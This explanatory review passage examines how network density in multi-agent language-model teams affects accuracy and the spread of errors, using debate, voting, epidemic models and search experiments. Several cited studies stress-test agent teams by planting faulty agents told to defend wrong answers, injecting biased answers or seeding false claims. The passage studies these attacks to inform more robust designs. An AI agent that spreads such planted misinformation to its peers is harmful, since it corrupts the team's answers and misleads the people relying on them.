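In Li and colleagues' experiments, full debate and the ring both beat self-consistency in all seven rows. But they reported token use only for the debates, so their results don't show how self-consistency would have scored with the same number of tokens. In the ten-agent test, agents that revised alone and then voted did better than every debating team and used fewer tokens than even the sparsest one.

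A larger model did not change this result. With Qwen2.5-32B on the arithmetic questions, full debate scored 58.6%, while agents revising their answers alone scored 63.0% at less than a third of the cost. By the third round of debate, an average of 96.5% of agents supported the same answer, and no team's answer had changed since the second round. The test had only 100 questions and didn't include a sparse network. None of the studies that varied density used a current frontier model. On easier tests, such a model might score too high for density to make a visible difference, since GPT-5.6 Luna already scored 98% on GSM8K with agents connected in a ring.

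*Think More or Read More?* gives the broadest comparison between debate and a vote. Its 980 tests cover five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four sets of questions, and a range of team sizes and context windows. The context window is the maximum number of tokens an agent can read and write in total. A vote among agents that never communicated matched or beat debate in 93% of the tests. The vote was significantly better in 57% of the tests, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the difference was not significant in the rest.

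The vote's lead depended heavily on the size of the window. With 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points, or by 13.7 points after leaving out cases where agents had almost no room to write. With 6,000 tokens, it led by less than one point.

The explanation is that every token spent on reading is one fewer for reasoning. The paper writes this for full debate, but it carries over to any network by counting only the peers an agent reads. If the window holds W tokens, the question and fixed instructions take up q, and each of d peers sends a message of m tokens, then the agent has

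W − q − dm

tokens left to work out its answer. Suppose W = 4,000, q = 200 and m = 400. In a team of six, an agent in the complete network has 1,800 tokens left and an agent in the ring has 3,000. If the problem takes about 2,500 tokens to solve, the ring will do much better, even if every peer message is harmless. An agent that reads nothing has 3,800.

This advantage disappears with a larger window. Debate could then win only if the peers' messages contained something useful, and the paper found that reading a peer's message had a small and sometimes negative effect on an agent's best achievable accuracy. However, it cites a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate beat voting when each agent had its own context.

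## How far does one agent's wrong answer spread?

Researchers measure how an error spreads by planting one. They run the team on a question normally, then again with one agent forced to give a wrong answer and everything else unchanged. If the team's answer goes from right to wrong, the planted error is the likely cause.

### One forced answer among six agents

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare networks of different density. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU. Unlike in a debate, the agents answered in a fixed order, and each could read only agents that came before it. In the densest network, every agent read all its predecessors, which takes 15 links. Shen and colleagues removed links at random until they reached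 a chain of 5 links, in which each agent reads only the one just before it.

They ran two tests. In the first, they took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. In the second, they took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. Let c(i) be 1 if forcing agent i's answer changes whether the team is right, and 0 if it doesn't. For a team of N agents, the network's score on a question is

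(1/N) × the sum over all agents of c(i) / √d(i),

where d(i) is agent i's degree.

Wrong answers had the most effect in the full network, and their effect score was up to 19% lower in the chain. Right answers had the least effect in the chain, and their effect score was 10.5% higher in the full network. The team's ordinary accuracy was highest somewhere between the chain and the full network.

Dividing by the square root of degree makes the gap look smaller than it was. Shen and colleagues do this because well-connected agents have more influence, but that extra influence is part of the effect of density. Suppose a forced answer changed the result equally often in both networks. Every agent in the full network has degree 5, so each change would count for 1/√5, or 0.45. In the chain, the two end agents have degree 1 and the other four have degree 2, so a change would count for 0.80 on average.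 The chain would then score 1.8 times as high as the full network, even though forced answers changed the result no more often there.

The chain scored lower. If the reported percentages are relative changes, a wrong answer changed the team's result at least about twice as often in the full network as in the chain, and a right answer changed it at least 1.7 times as often.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Shen and colleagues report no control in which the team simply answered the questions again.

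### More influence for right and wrong answers

Both tests measure how much one agent influences the team. Denser communication increased this influence whether the agent was right or wrong, so its net effect depends on how often agents are right and whether their peers can tell.

Suppose a team would be right on 80% of questions without a certain agent, and that agent is independently right on 70%. The agent is right when the team is wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of questions, and wrong when the team is right on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If its right answers win the team over with probability r and its wrong answers with probability w, the team's accuracy changes by

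0.14r − 0.24w.

With r and w both at 10%, listening to this agent lowers the team's accuracy by one percentage point. If extra links double both probabilities, the loss doubles to two points. The agent helps only if its right answers are more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times as persuasive as its wrong ones. More generally, r/w has to exceed the odds that the team is right divided by the odds that the agent is right. An agent that is more reliable than the rest of the team can therefore help even if nobody can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

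*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports the same two-sided effect in networks that Gemini-3.5-Flash agents formed themselves. False claims that started with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those that started at the edge, but true evidence also spread better from the centre. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use an epidemic model to derive a similar conflict between pooling evidence and containing errors.

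Shen and colleagues conclude that accurate agents should have many links and error-prone agents few, and they designed their system, EIB-Learner, to arrange this. Their evidence that moderate density is best in general is less convincing. With GPT-4o on MMLU, the chain scored 83.0%, a random network 84.3% and the full network 82.4%. The test had only 153 questions, so the best and worst networks differed by just three correct answers.

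Over six benchmarks, the same networks averaged 84.5%, 85.3% and 82.2%. The full network may do worse partly because its links are one-way, since a standard debate averaged 87.5%. In a one-way network, the first agent receives no replies, so the other agents can't get it to correct a mistake.

### A faulty agent in a two-way discussion

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested networks of six GPT-4o-mini agents in which linked agents read each other's responses. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. All six first answered alone, then revised their answers nine times. The questions were 153 true-or-false facts, 127 common-sense questions and 113 grade-school mathematics problems.

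The table compares the five honest agents' final accuracy with the accuracy of the same network without a faulty agent.

| Network | Links | Honest agents that read the faulty one | Points lost: facts | Points lost: common sense | Points lost: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Tree | 5 | 2 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Cycle | 6 | 2 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Wheel | 10 | 5 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
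| Complete | 15 | 5 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

(*NetSafe* calls the fourth network a star, but the path lengths and centrality it reports are those of a wheel, with the faulty agent at the hub.)

Yu, Wang and colleagues conclude that highly connected teams are more vulnerable to misinformation, but the number of links explains these results poorly. The complete network has the most links, yet it lost about as much as the cycle on facts and half as much as the wheel. All five honest agents read the faulty agent's answer in both the wheel and the complete network. That answer is one of three that each of them reads in the wheel but one of five in the complete network, so the extra links diluted the error.

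This protection largely disappeared with two faulty agents. The honest agents' accuracy on facts fell from 80.4% to 58.5% in the complete network, but only from 84.2% to 81.4% in the chain. The two faulty agents were probably next to each other at one end of the chain, where only one honest agent could read either of them directly.

Moving the faulty agent from the hub of the wheel to the rim raised the other agents' accuracy on common-sense questions only from 53.5% to 55.5%. With nine rounds of revision, an error that starts at the rim has plenty of time to reach the hub and spread from there.

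The agents' ability to recognise the error made a much larger difference. When the faulty agent defended crude stereotypes, the others rejected them at least 99.8% of the time in every network. Density even helped correct the faulty agent, which eventually gave the right answer 22.8% of the time in the complete network but at most 10.9% of the time in the tree.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model, was far easier to mislead. Its honest agents initially judged 76% to 79% of the true-or-false facts correctly, but their final accuracy was 28.6% in the chain, 18.9% in the complete network and 9.4% in the wheel. Guessing would have given about 50%, so most of them had adopted the false answers. GPT-4o-mini agents in a complete network finished at 80.4% on the same facts, so the choice of model mattered more than the network.

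### When a chain is the weakest network

The chain did well in *NetSafe* and in Shen and colleagues' first experiment, but badly in other tests. When Shen and colleagues gave one GPT-4o agent misleading instructions, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy. It's hard to say why this differs from their GPT-3.5 results, partly because they don't specify how the agents reached a final answer in the first experiment. An error near the end of a chain affects few votes if all the agents vote, but it can decide the result if only the last agent's answer counts.

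Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, also found that chains were the most fragile. They took six existing multi-agent systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each faulty by changing its instructions or its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. Average performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where work passes from one agent to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk to each other as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones.

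The hierarchical systems probably did best because several agents worked on the same problem and a higher-level agent compared their answers. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it could only test or repair that code. The six systems also differed in their prompts, roles and number of agents, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of links. It does suggest that a second attempt at the same task can matter more than having few links.

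Scores were lower when the faulty agent was one that gave instructions. In a two-agent programming system, the score was 25.3 with a fault in the agent giving instructions and 29.3 with a fault in the agent carrying them out. In a five-agent system, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Moving the fault doesn't change the links between agents in either system, so these differences come from the agents' roles.

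Some planted errors improved the results. In one case, an agent noticed a planted bug and asked for a correction, which also fixed a bug that had been there from the start. Corrupting more of a message generally did more harm. But in three of the six systems, raising the share of corrupted lines from 40% to 60% improved performance, apparently because the errors became too obvious to miss.

### Newer models

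Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, repeated this kind of test on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. Five copies of a model made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced some answers with ones based openly on the person's gender and counted how many later decisions changed. They also compared repeated runs with no replaced answers to estimate how much change to expect from chance.

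Agents in dense teams changed their decisions least when other agents' answers were replaced. With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the planted bias most, replacing the answers of four of the five agents changed 12% of later decisions in the fully connected team. In a one-way chain, replacing the first agent's answer changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions, and replacing the second agent's answer changed 32% of the third agent's.

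An agent's position strongly affected its influence in the star, where a central agent answered first, four outer agents responded, and the central agent then made the final decision. Replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents barely affected the final decision, and replacing all four changed it about 13.5% of the time. One possible reason for the contrast with *NetSafe*'s wheel is that the star allowed only one exchange, so the outer agents had no chance to spread an error through the centre and back.

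Everyone in this study's dense teams answered alone before reading anything, whereas agents later in the chain saw a colleague's answer before forming their own. That difference is a more likely explanation for the percentages above than how the teams reached a final decision. Dense teams took a majority vote, while chains and stars left the decision to one agent, but voting can't explain the percentages because they count individual agents' decisions. The agents in *NetSafe*'s chain also answered alone first, which may help explain why that chain held up so well. None of these experiments varied density and independent first answers separately.

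The wording of an error also affected how far it spread. Chataigner and colleagues extended the chain so that the first agent made the final decision after reading the fifth agent's answer. That decision changed about 14% of the time when the fifth agent gave a biased answer, and 28% of the time when the fourth agent gave one and the fifth passed it on in its own words. They suggest that agents reject an openly prejudiced argument more easily than a paraphrase. If so, a longer path can make an error harder to catch.

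Agents sometimes changed their decisions without copying an error. A Gemma model with 26 billion parameters changed up to 30% of its decisions in the chain, but it tended to move away from the planted bias. A test that counts only changes would overstate how suggestible this model was.

### An error that every agent receives

In most of these experiments, the error starts with one agent. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with putting an error in the material that all the agents receive. The study used three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and six types of team, including chains, debates and hierarchies. The questions required agents to combine facts from several documents.

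A factual error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, averaged over the six types of team. The same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Without a planted error, the largest model was the most accurate in every type of team, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received one.

Removing links can't contain an error that reaches every agent directly, as with Holman and Bruner's drug company. The same applies to mistakes that copies of a model share, because each agent is inclined to make them before it reads anything from its peers.

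## When does an error die out, and when does it multiply?

A false claim can spread widely through a large team if each agent that repeats it persuades, on average, more than one other agent to repeat it too. Niu and colleagues take this rule from epidemiology and use it to model one false claim passing between language model agents. They then ask whether a network can contain such claims and still give each agent enough independent opinions to be accurate.

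### From one agent to the next

In this model, an agent is always in one of four states:

- It has not met the claim.
- It has received the claim but not repeated it.
- It is repeating the claim, or relying on it, as if it were true.
- It has rejected the claim and still has the correction available.

An agent that receives the claim either adopts it or rejects it. An agent that is repeating the claim may later correct itself, and may then lose the correction and become open to the claim again. Some agents check the claim before anyone sends it to them. Researchers can assign all these states from a message log, without guessing what an agent believes.

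The reproduction factor, R, is the average number of new repeaters that each repeating agent creates while the claim is still rare. Below 1, the claim tends to die out, and above 1 it tends to multiply. If all agents are equally easy to persuade and all links are equally strong,

R = q × t × λ.

Here q is the chance that an agent that receives the claim adopts it, t is the average number of times the claim crosses one link before the sender stops repeating it, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. If every agent forwarded every message to all its neighbours, the number of copies would grow in the long run by an average factor of λ per step.

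In a regular network, where all agents have the same degree, λ equals that degree. Hubs make it larger than the average degree. If one central agent is linked to 31 others, a message from the centre becomes 31 copies, and each recipient sends one copy back. The number of copies grows 31-fold every two steps, so λ is √31, or about 5.6, although the average degree is below 2. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that λ cannot exceed the highest degree in the network.

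### Enough neighbours to be right

Having fewer links helps keep R low but limits accuracy. Niu and colleagues give each agent one private signal and one signal from each neighbour, all independent and equally likely to be right. The agent goes with the majority and breaks ties at random.

In their example, 32 agents receive signals that are each right 65% of the time, and each agent has to be right 90% of the time. With 15 neighbours an agent reaches 88.7%, and with 16 it reaches 90.1%, so everyone needs at least 16. Niu and colleagues set t at 0.12, which gives these results for regular networks:

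| Neighbours per agent | Accuracy of the local majority | R if q = 1/6 | R if q = 1/3 | R if q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.8% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 87.1% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 90.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94.0% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 31 | 95.8% | 0.62 | 1.24 | 2.48 |

When agents adopt one false claim in three, R stays below 1 up to 24 neighbours, so networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meet both requirements. When they adopt one in six, R stays below 1 even in the complete network. When they adopt two in three, R passes 1 at 13 neighbours, and no network meets both requirements. Making the network irregular doesn't help, because λ is never smaller than the average degree. Once q reaches about 0.52, no network can meet both requirements.

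The conflict is fairly mild even with q = 2/3, since a network with 12 neighbours per agent keeps R just below 1 and misses the accuracy target by only three points.

The result also depends on requiring every agent to be right. If the team only needs one answer, the 32 agents could vote without exchanging messages. With the same independent signals, their majority would be right about 96% of the time, and no error could spread. The model is therefore most relevant to teams whose members each act on their own conclusions. Even for those teams, 16 neighbours may be too few if the agents share errors.

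The value of t matters just as much, and Niu and colleagues chose 0.12 only as an illustration. In a standard debate, every linked agent reads every message, so t is at least 1. With 16 neighbours per agent, R would then stay below 1 only if agents adopted fewer than one in 16 of the false claims they received.

### Just below the threshold

An R below 1 does not guarantee that an error stays small. Early in its spread, one error leads to an average total of

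1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

repeaters, counting the first. For R = 0.64 the total is about 3, but for R = 0.96 it is 25. The real figure for 32 agents would be lower, because the claim would run out of new agents to reach. Still, the upper end of the usable range is much riskier than the lower end, and a cautious designer would stay close to 16 neighbours.

Niu and colleagues also simulated the process 21,000 times on regular networks of 32 agents, counting a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours (R = 0.64) and 19.6% with 30 neighbours (R = 1.20). With q = 2/3, they occurred in 26.6% of runs with 16 neighbours (R = 1.28) and 58.4% with 30. The risk rose gradually instead of jumping at R = 1, and most errors stayed small even at R = 1.28.

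### When each sender has a fixed amount of influence

So far, an agent with twice as many neighbours has had twice as much influence. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender whose total influence is fixed at b and divided equally among its recipients. With k recipients, each link carries b/k. The sender then creates

k × q × (b/k) = q × b

new repeaters on average, whatever the value of k. Density drops out of the threshold. The result also holds for irregular and one-way networks, provided that every agent has at least one recipient and all agents are equally easy to persuade.

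The course of an outbreak can still depend on density even when R is the same, because R describes only the beginning, when nearly every contact is with an agent that has not encountered the claim. In simulations with b = 1.8 and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 in every network, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%.

The mathematics comes from older work on disease. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009) compares infected individuals who contact one neighbour at a time with those who contact all their neighbours at once. Density affects the epidemic threshold only in the second case.

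They also worked out the cases in between, where an individual makes a fixed number of contacts, each with a randomly chosen neighbour. With five contacts per step, some may go to the same neighbour, so the average number of different neighbours reached is 1.9 for an individual with two neighbours, 3.4 with five and 4.7 with 31. This average takes the place of λ in regular networks. Adding links therefore raises the risk at first, but has little further effect once an individual has many more neighbours than contacts.

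### Which case is a shared transcript?

A sender's influence is limited when it has to contact other agents one by one or can send only a few messages. In a debate, every linked agent gets the sender's full answer, however many there are, so exposure per link seems to be fixed on the sender's side.

But each reader in a denser network also has more to read, which seemed to dilute a single faulty agent's error in *NetSafe*'s complete network. If readers divided a fixed amount of attention equally, density would again have no net effect, because each agent would have k times as many readers, each giving it 1/k of the attention. Niu and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case because it leaves out limits on attention.

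The available measurements suggest partial dilution. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a similar epidemic model to the messages of agent teams. The estimated chance that a false claim passed along a link in one round was 92% in a chain, 67% in a star and 37% in a mesh, where agents broadcast to each other. These figures should have been about equal if exposure per link were fixed, though other differences between the workflows could also have affected them. In the fitted model, the claim still ended up with 98% of the agents in the mesh, and agents almost never dropped it once they had adopted it.

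*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while the experimenter injected false claims. R was 0.86 in a ring, where each agent has two neighbors, and 1.13 in the complete network, where each has five. Dividing R by the number of neighbors gives about 0.43 per link in the ring and 0.23 in the complete network. Each link contributed less in the complete network, but R was still higher because there were more links. R was highest, at 1.21, in a network with hubs.

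The direction of Jamshidi's results is more believable than the exact values. The study reports an R of 0.34 for a single agent, even though that agent has no one to pass a claim to. It also reports an average cascade size of 7.6 for a team of six under the heaviest attack, so cascade size can't simply be a count of agents.

A shared transcript probably lies between the two cases, closer to fixed exposure per link when it is short and closer to divided influence as it grows. Old messages also stay readable in a transcript, which neither case includes. A sender that corrects itself in the model stops spreading the claim, but in a transcript others can still read its earlier message along with the correction.

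### A controlled test with six agents

Niu and colleagues tested the per-link version with six instances of xAI's grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source that gave the right answer, and the prompt displayed that source's reliability. The six reliabilities were 74%, 78%, 80%, 82%, 86% and 90%. The experimenters then made one agent give the wrong answer, which its neighbours saw as a report with 80% reliability. Agents that adopted the wrong answer passed it on in the same way.

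All 36 questions ran for one step in each network, and 12 of them continued until the error stopped spreading.

| Network | Neighbours | Average adoptions in the first step | Share of exposed agents adopting | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| Four neighbours each | 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Complete | 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

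More links exposed more agents to the error, while the chance that an exposed agent adopted it stayed the same. This fits the per-link model, but the experiment's design largely determined the numbers in advance. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the source rated more reliable. They adopted the error if their own source was rated 74% or 78%, answered that they were unsure at 80%, and otherwise kept the right answer. Two agents in six could therefore adopt the error. The experimenters rotated the ratings and the starting agent evenly, so the average number of first-step adoptions had to be one third of the degree.

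The last column plateaus for a similar reason. The network with four neighbours per agent already carried the error to every agent that would accept it, so adding the remaining links did not spread it further. In the cycle, agents with better sources sometimes blocked its spread.

This also explains why the error stopped in the complete network, even though exposed agents had a one-in-three chance of adopting it on average, which would give an R of 1.667 under the formula. The formula treats every agent as equally gullible, but here two agents always adopted the error and the others never did. A small team with a few gullible members may therefore stop an error that would take over a team with the same average gullibility spread evenly.

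The test shows that the model's mechanism can operate among real language model agents, but not how often they adopt false claims in ordinary work. Normal messages don't come with accurate reliability scores, and their senders usually argue for their answers. Each agent also decided only once, when the error first reached it, so the test left out repeated exposure, later correction and forgetting. It also didn't measure whether extra links improved accuracy when nobody had planted an error, so it provides no direct evidence that an intermediate density is best.

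### Where a single threshold falls short

The formula does not show how far an error spreads in a one-way chain. No message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so λ and R are both zero. Yet an error can reach every later agent before the chain ends. In Xie and colleagues' fitted model, it reached 92% of the agents in their chain. For a short workflow, it is more useful to know how far an error gets before the work is finished than whether it could keep growing indefinitely.

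*From Local Errors to System Failures* offers a method better suited to such workflows. Yu and colleagues measured how much an error in each agent's input changed that agent's output. They then combined these responses along each route to the final answer and added up the routes. Their predictions of how strongly errors would affect the result in different experimental conditions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects. Estimates that went straight from the planted error to the final answer, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47.

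Eigenvalues from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three copies of a DeepSeek model judge each other's work and tracked how their preferences for certain reasoning styles spread. About 1.3% of the original influence survived three steps in a chain, while connecting every agent to the others made all three agents' choices of style less varied. Liu set each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any influence from others pushes the largest eigenvalue above 1, as Liu acknowledges. The reported value of 1.39 therefore doesn't by itself show an R above 1. The measured influence was also noisy, averaging 0.20 between agents compared with 0.13 when coin flips replaced the judges.

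A more basic problem is that the epidemic model treats each exposure as a separate chance to adopt a claim. People often need to hear something from several others before they accept it, which researchers call complex contagion. Language model agents may behave similarly. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that agents rarely change a belief when few neighbours disagree, but become much more likely to once the number who disagree passes a threshold. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) attributes a similar finding to Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025).

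If an agent had to hear a claim from two neighbours before accepting it, one agent's error could not spread in any network. The error could spread if two agents made it, and density would then matter more than the formula suggests. Among 32 agents, the chance that a given other agent is linked to both of those agents is 0.2% in a ring, 26% when each agent has 16 neighbours, and 100% in the complete network.

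Denser communication could also dilute an error. If agents respond to the share of their neighbours who repeat a claim, two neighbours out of 31 may not persuade anyone, whereas two out of two in a ring probably would. The effect of density therefore depends partly on whether agents react to the number or the proportion of peers who disagree with them. The grok-4.3 test can't settle this, because its agents compared the same two reliability scores however many neighbours repeated the error.

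## What happens when agents search or hold different information?

In many real jobs, unlike in a standard debate, agents gather new evidence or start with different parts of the evidence. Agents looking for a better design collect results as they work, and agents in a large company may each have documents the others have never seen.

These tasks are closer to the situation of Zollman's doctors, because a message can contain information that its reader could not have worked out alone. Cutting a link therefore loses more useful information than it does in a debate. It might also have a larger benefit, because a team that copies an early success may stop looking for anything better.

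### Sixteen agents searching a map

In a study by He and colleagues, language model agents did the search task that Mason and Watts had given to people. The map is a grid of 101 by 101 points, each with a hidden payoff between 0 and 100. In each of 15 rounds, all 16 agents pick a point and learn its payoff. They also see which points their three neighbours have picked so far and the payoffs of those points. The agents were copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they played on 60 different maps in each of the eight networks.

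When agents were instructed to make their first move at random, average payoff fell by 1.37 points for each unit of path length (p = 0.003). That is a difference of about 2.3 points between the networks with the shortest and longest paths. Without that instruction, payoff fell by 0.41 points per unit, which could easily be chance (p = 0.619).

The effect runs in the same direction as it did with human players. Longer paths between agents gave no special advantage on rugged maps, although they had done better there in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. Short paths mainly helped agents find good points sooner, and by the last round path length made no measurable difference.

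The first move mattered much more than the network. By default, agents started at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so a team of 16 usually learned a single payoff in its first round and had no variety of starting points for sparse links to protect. One added sentence asking for a random first move raised average payoff by 9.44 points, over three times the effect of the network. It also raised the share of games in which some agent found a point worth at least 99 from 25–54% to 62–76%, depending on the difficulty of the map.

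The agents also copied their neighbours more often than people did. He and colleagues count a move as copying if it lands within three grid steps of a neighbour's previous move. By this measure, agents copied in 77% of moves by default and 86% after a random start, compared with 54% for people. The measure probably overstates deliberate copying, because it includes an agent that stays at a good point its neighbours have also reached. Two statistical search programs that saw the same information had copying rates of about 75% and found a point worth 99 or more in 91% to 99% of games.

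Copying helped the language model agents less than it helped people or the search programs. The correlation between copying and earnings was almost 0.9 for the search programs and 0.69 for people, but only 0.25 for the default agents and 0.42 for those with random starts. He and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly followed their neighbours' positions and gave too little weight to those neighbours' payoffs.

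The eight networks differ in path length but not in density, so the experiment can't show whether agents would do better with one neighbour or with fifteen. Each point also gives the same reward every time, so bad luck never makes a good point look bad, as it often does with the better drug in Zollman's model.

### Do language models explore enough?

Agents that explore freely need sparse links less, so the case for sparse links depends partly on how freely language models explore. Researchers usually test this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" without knowing their average payoffs.

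The results suggest that many models behave like Zollman's doctors, who never try the drug they think is worse. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore. Training can raise their scores, but *When Greedy Wins* (2025) links the improvement to better use of what agents already know. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent that had to give arithmetic questions to one of two peers, without knowing which was better, also explored too little compared with a standard algorithm. Models that reason at length may do better. He and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such models explored much as people do when payoffs stayed fixed, but not when payoffs changed.

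Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied how watching each other affects agents with this tendency. Groups of ten agents played a bandit with 25 arms and noisy payoffs for 100 rounds. In some groups, an agent could look up one peer's last arm and payoff before choosing its own arm. In the others, agents worked alone.

Access to peers raised total reward by 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.0% for Ministral-3-14B, but lowered it by 20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Groups with this access also used more tokens per unit of reward. At equal token use, none of the three models showed a significant gain or loss across its eight runs. The peers' results were still useful, since a simple algorithm earned clearly more with access to them than when working alone.

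GPT-OSS agents usually gained by copying. In 93% of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare, the copied arm was better than anything the agent had found by itself. But the group as a whole tried far fewer arms than a group of isolated agents, so it missed discoveries that its members might have made on their own.

This resembles Zollman's trap, with real agents sharing noisy results and neglecting the alternatives. But narrow search can't be the whole explanation. When Jha and colleagues blocked copying in a random 15% of turns and made agents try a new arm instead, groups with access to peers still did no better than isolated ones. Deliberation caused some of the loss. Agents had one token budget for deciding whom to watch and which arm to pull, and Qwen agents with access to peers pulled an arm in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for those working alone. Reserving tokens for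 the pull didn't give groups with access to peers an advantage either.

In another experiment, agents wrote and revised instructions for their own tasks and could copy each other's. By the end, most agents' instructions descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions. The groups still performed about as well as independent agents that used the same number of tokens, so a large loss of variety doesn't always come with worse results.

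### Has anyone tested Zollman's model directly?

No published experiment seems to put language model agents in the place of Zollman's doctors and vary the density of their network. The closest is a game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026). Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, played for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent could take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an unknown option, which always returned 24, for a net reward of 16.

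The researchers added between 0 and 90 one-way links at random, where 90 links let every agent watch every other. The group's total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less, rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 with all 90. If every agent had chosen the unknown option from the first round, the total would have been

10 × 16 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 2,053.

The complete network was therefore close to perfect. But in this game a run of bad luck can't mislead the group, which is the danger sparse links are supposed to prevent, because one try permanently reveals the unknown option's value. The links also showed what peers had chosen but not what they had earned, while a public message told all ten agents the best reward anyone had found. Extra links could only encourage agents to imitate each other, which helped in this game.

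Imitation was harmful in another of Ilami and Heydari's games, where agents could keep their tokens or put them into a shared fund that benefited everyone. Agents copied each other's low contributions, and the group's reward fell from 9,299 when no agents were linked to 5,514 when all of them were linked to each other.

A proper test would need noisy trials, agents that choose what to try, and links that carry the results between agents. Jha and colleagues' bandit experiment has nearly all of this, but it would also need to fix which peers each agent can watch and then vary the number of those peers.

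### Forty-five agents hunting for bugs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a search task much closer to real work. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all of them could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code.

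With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of this gap reflects differences in token use and in where the agents could search. The coordinated agents found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2. Roughly half of the coordinated agents' finds were outside the core directories that the independent agents were limited to. Without those finds, the coordinated rate falls to about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent rate.

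Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, and Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary. But those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found, so most of the extra coverage came from the coordinated agents. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of bug and searched wherever they expected to find the most. The independent agents had no forum and weren't free to search elsewhere, so it's unclear how much communication itself contributed.

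Bug hunting is also a task where one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents a more interdependent job, building a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them, and the share of changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the swarms grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes, though the games were bad whichever model built them.

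Agents also chose similar projects when they could communicate. Anthropic asked each agent in one swarm to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures. These agents could have talked to each other and divided up the possibilities, whereas the 16 agents at the centre of the grid had no chance to talk before their first move.

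### When each agent knows something different

Social psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study groups whose members hold different information. Everyone in the group knows a set of facts that favours the wrong choice, and each member also has a private fact. The right choice becomes clear only when the group puts the private facts together. The members don't know in advance which facts are private.

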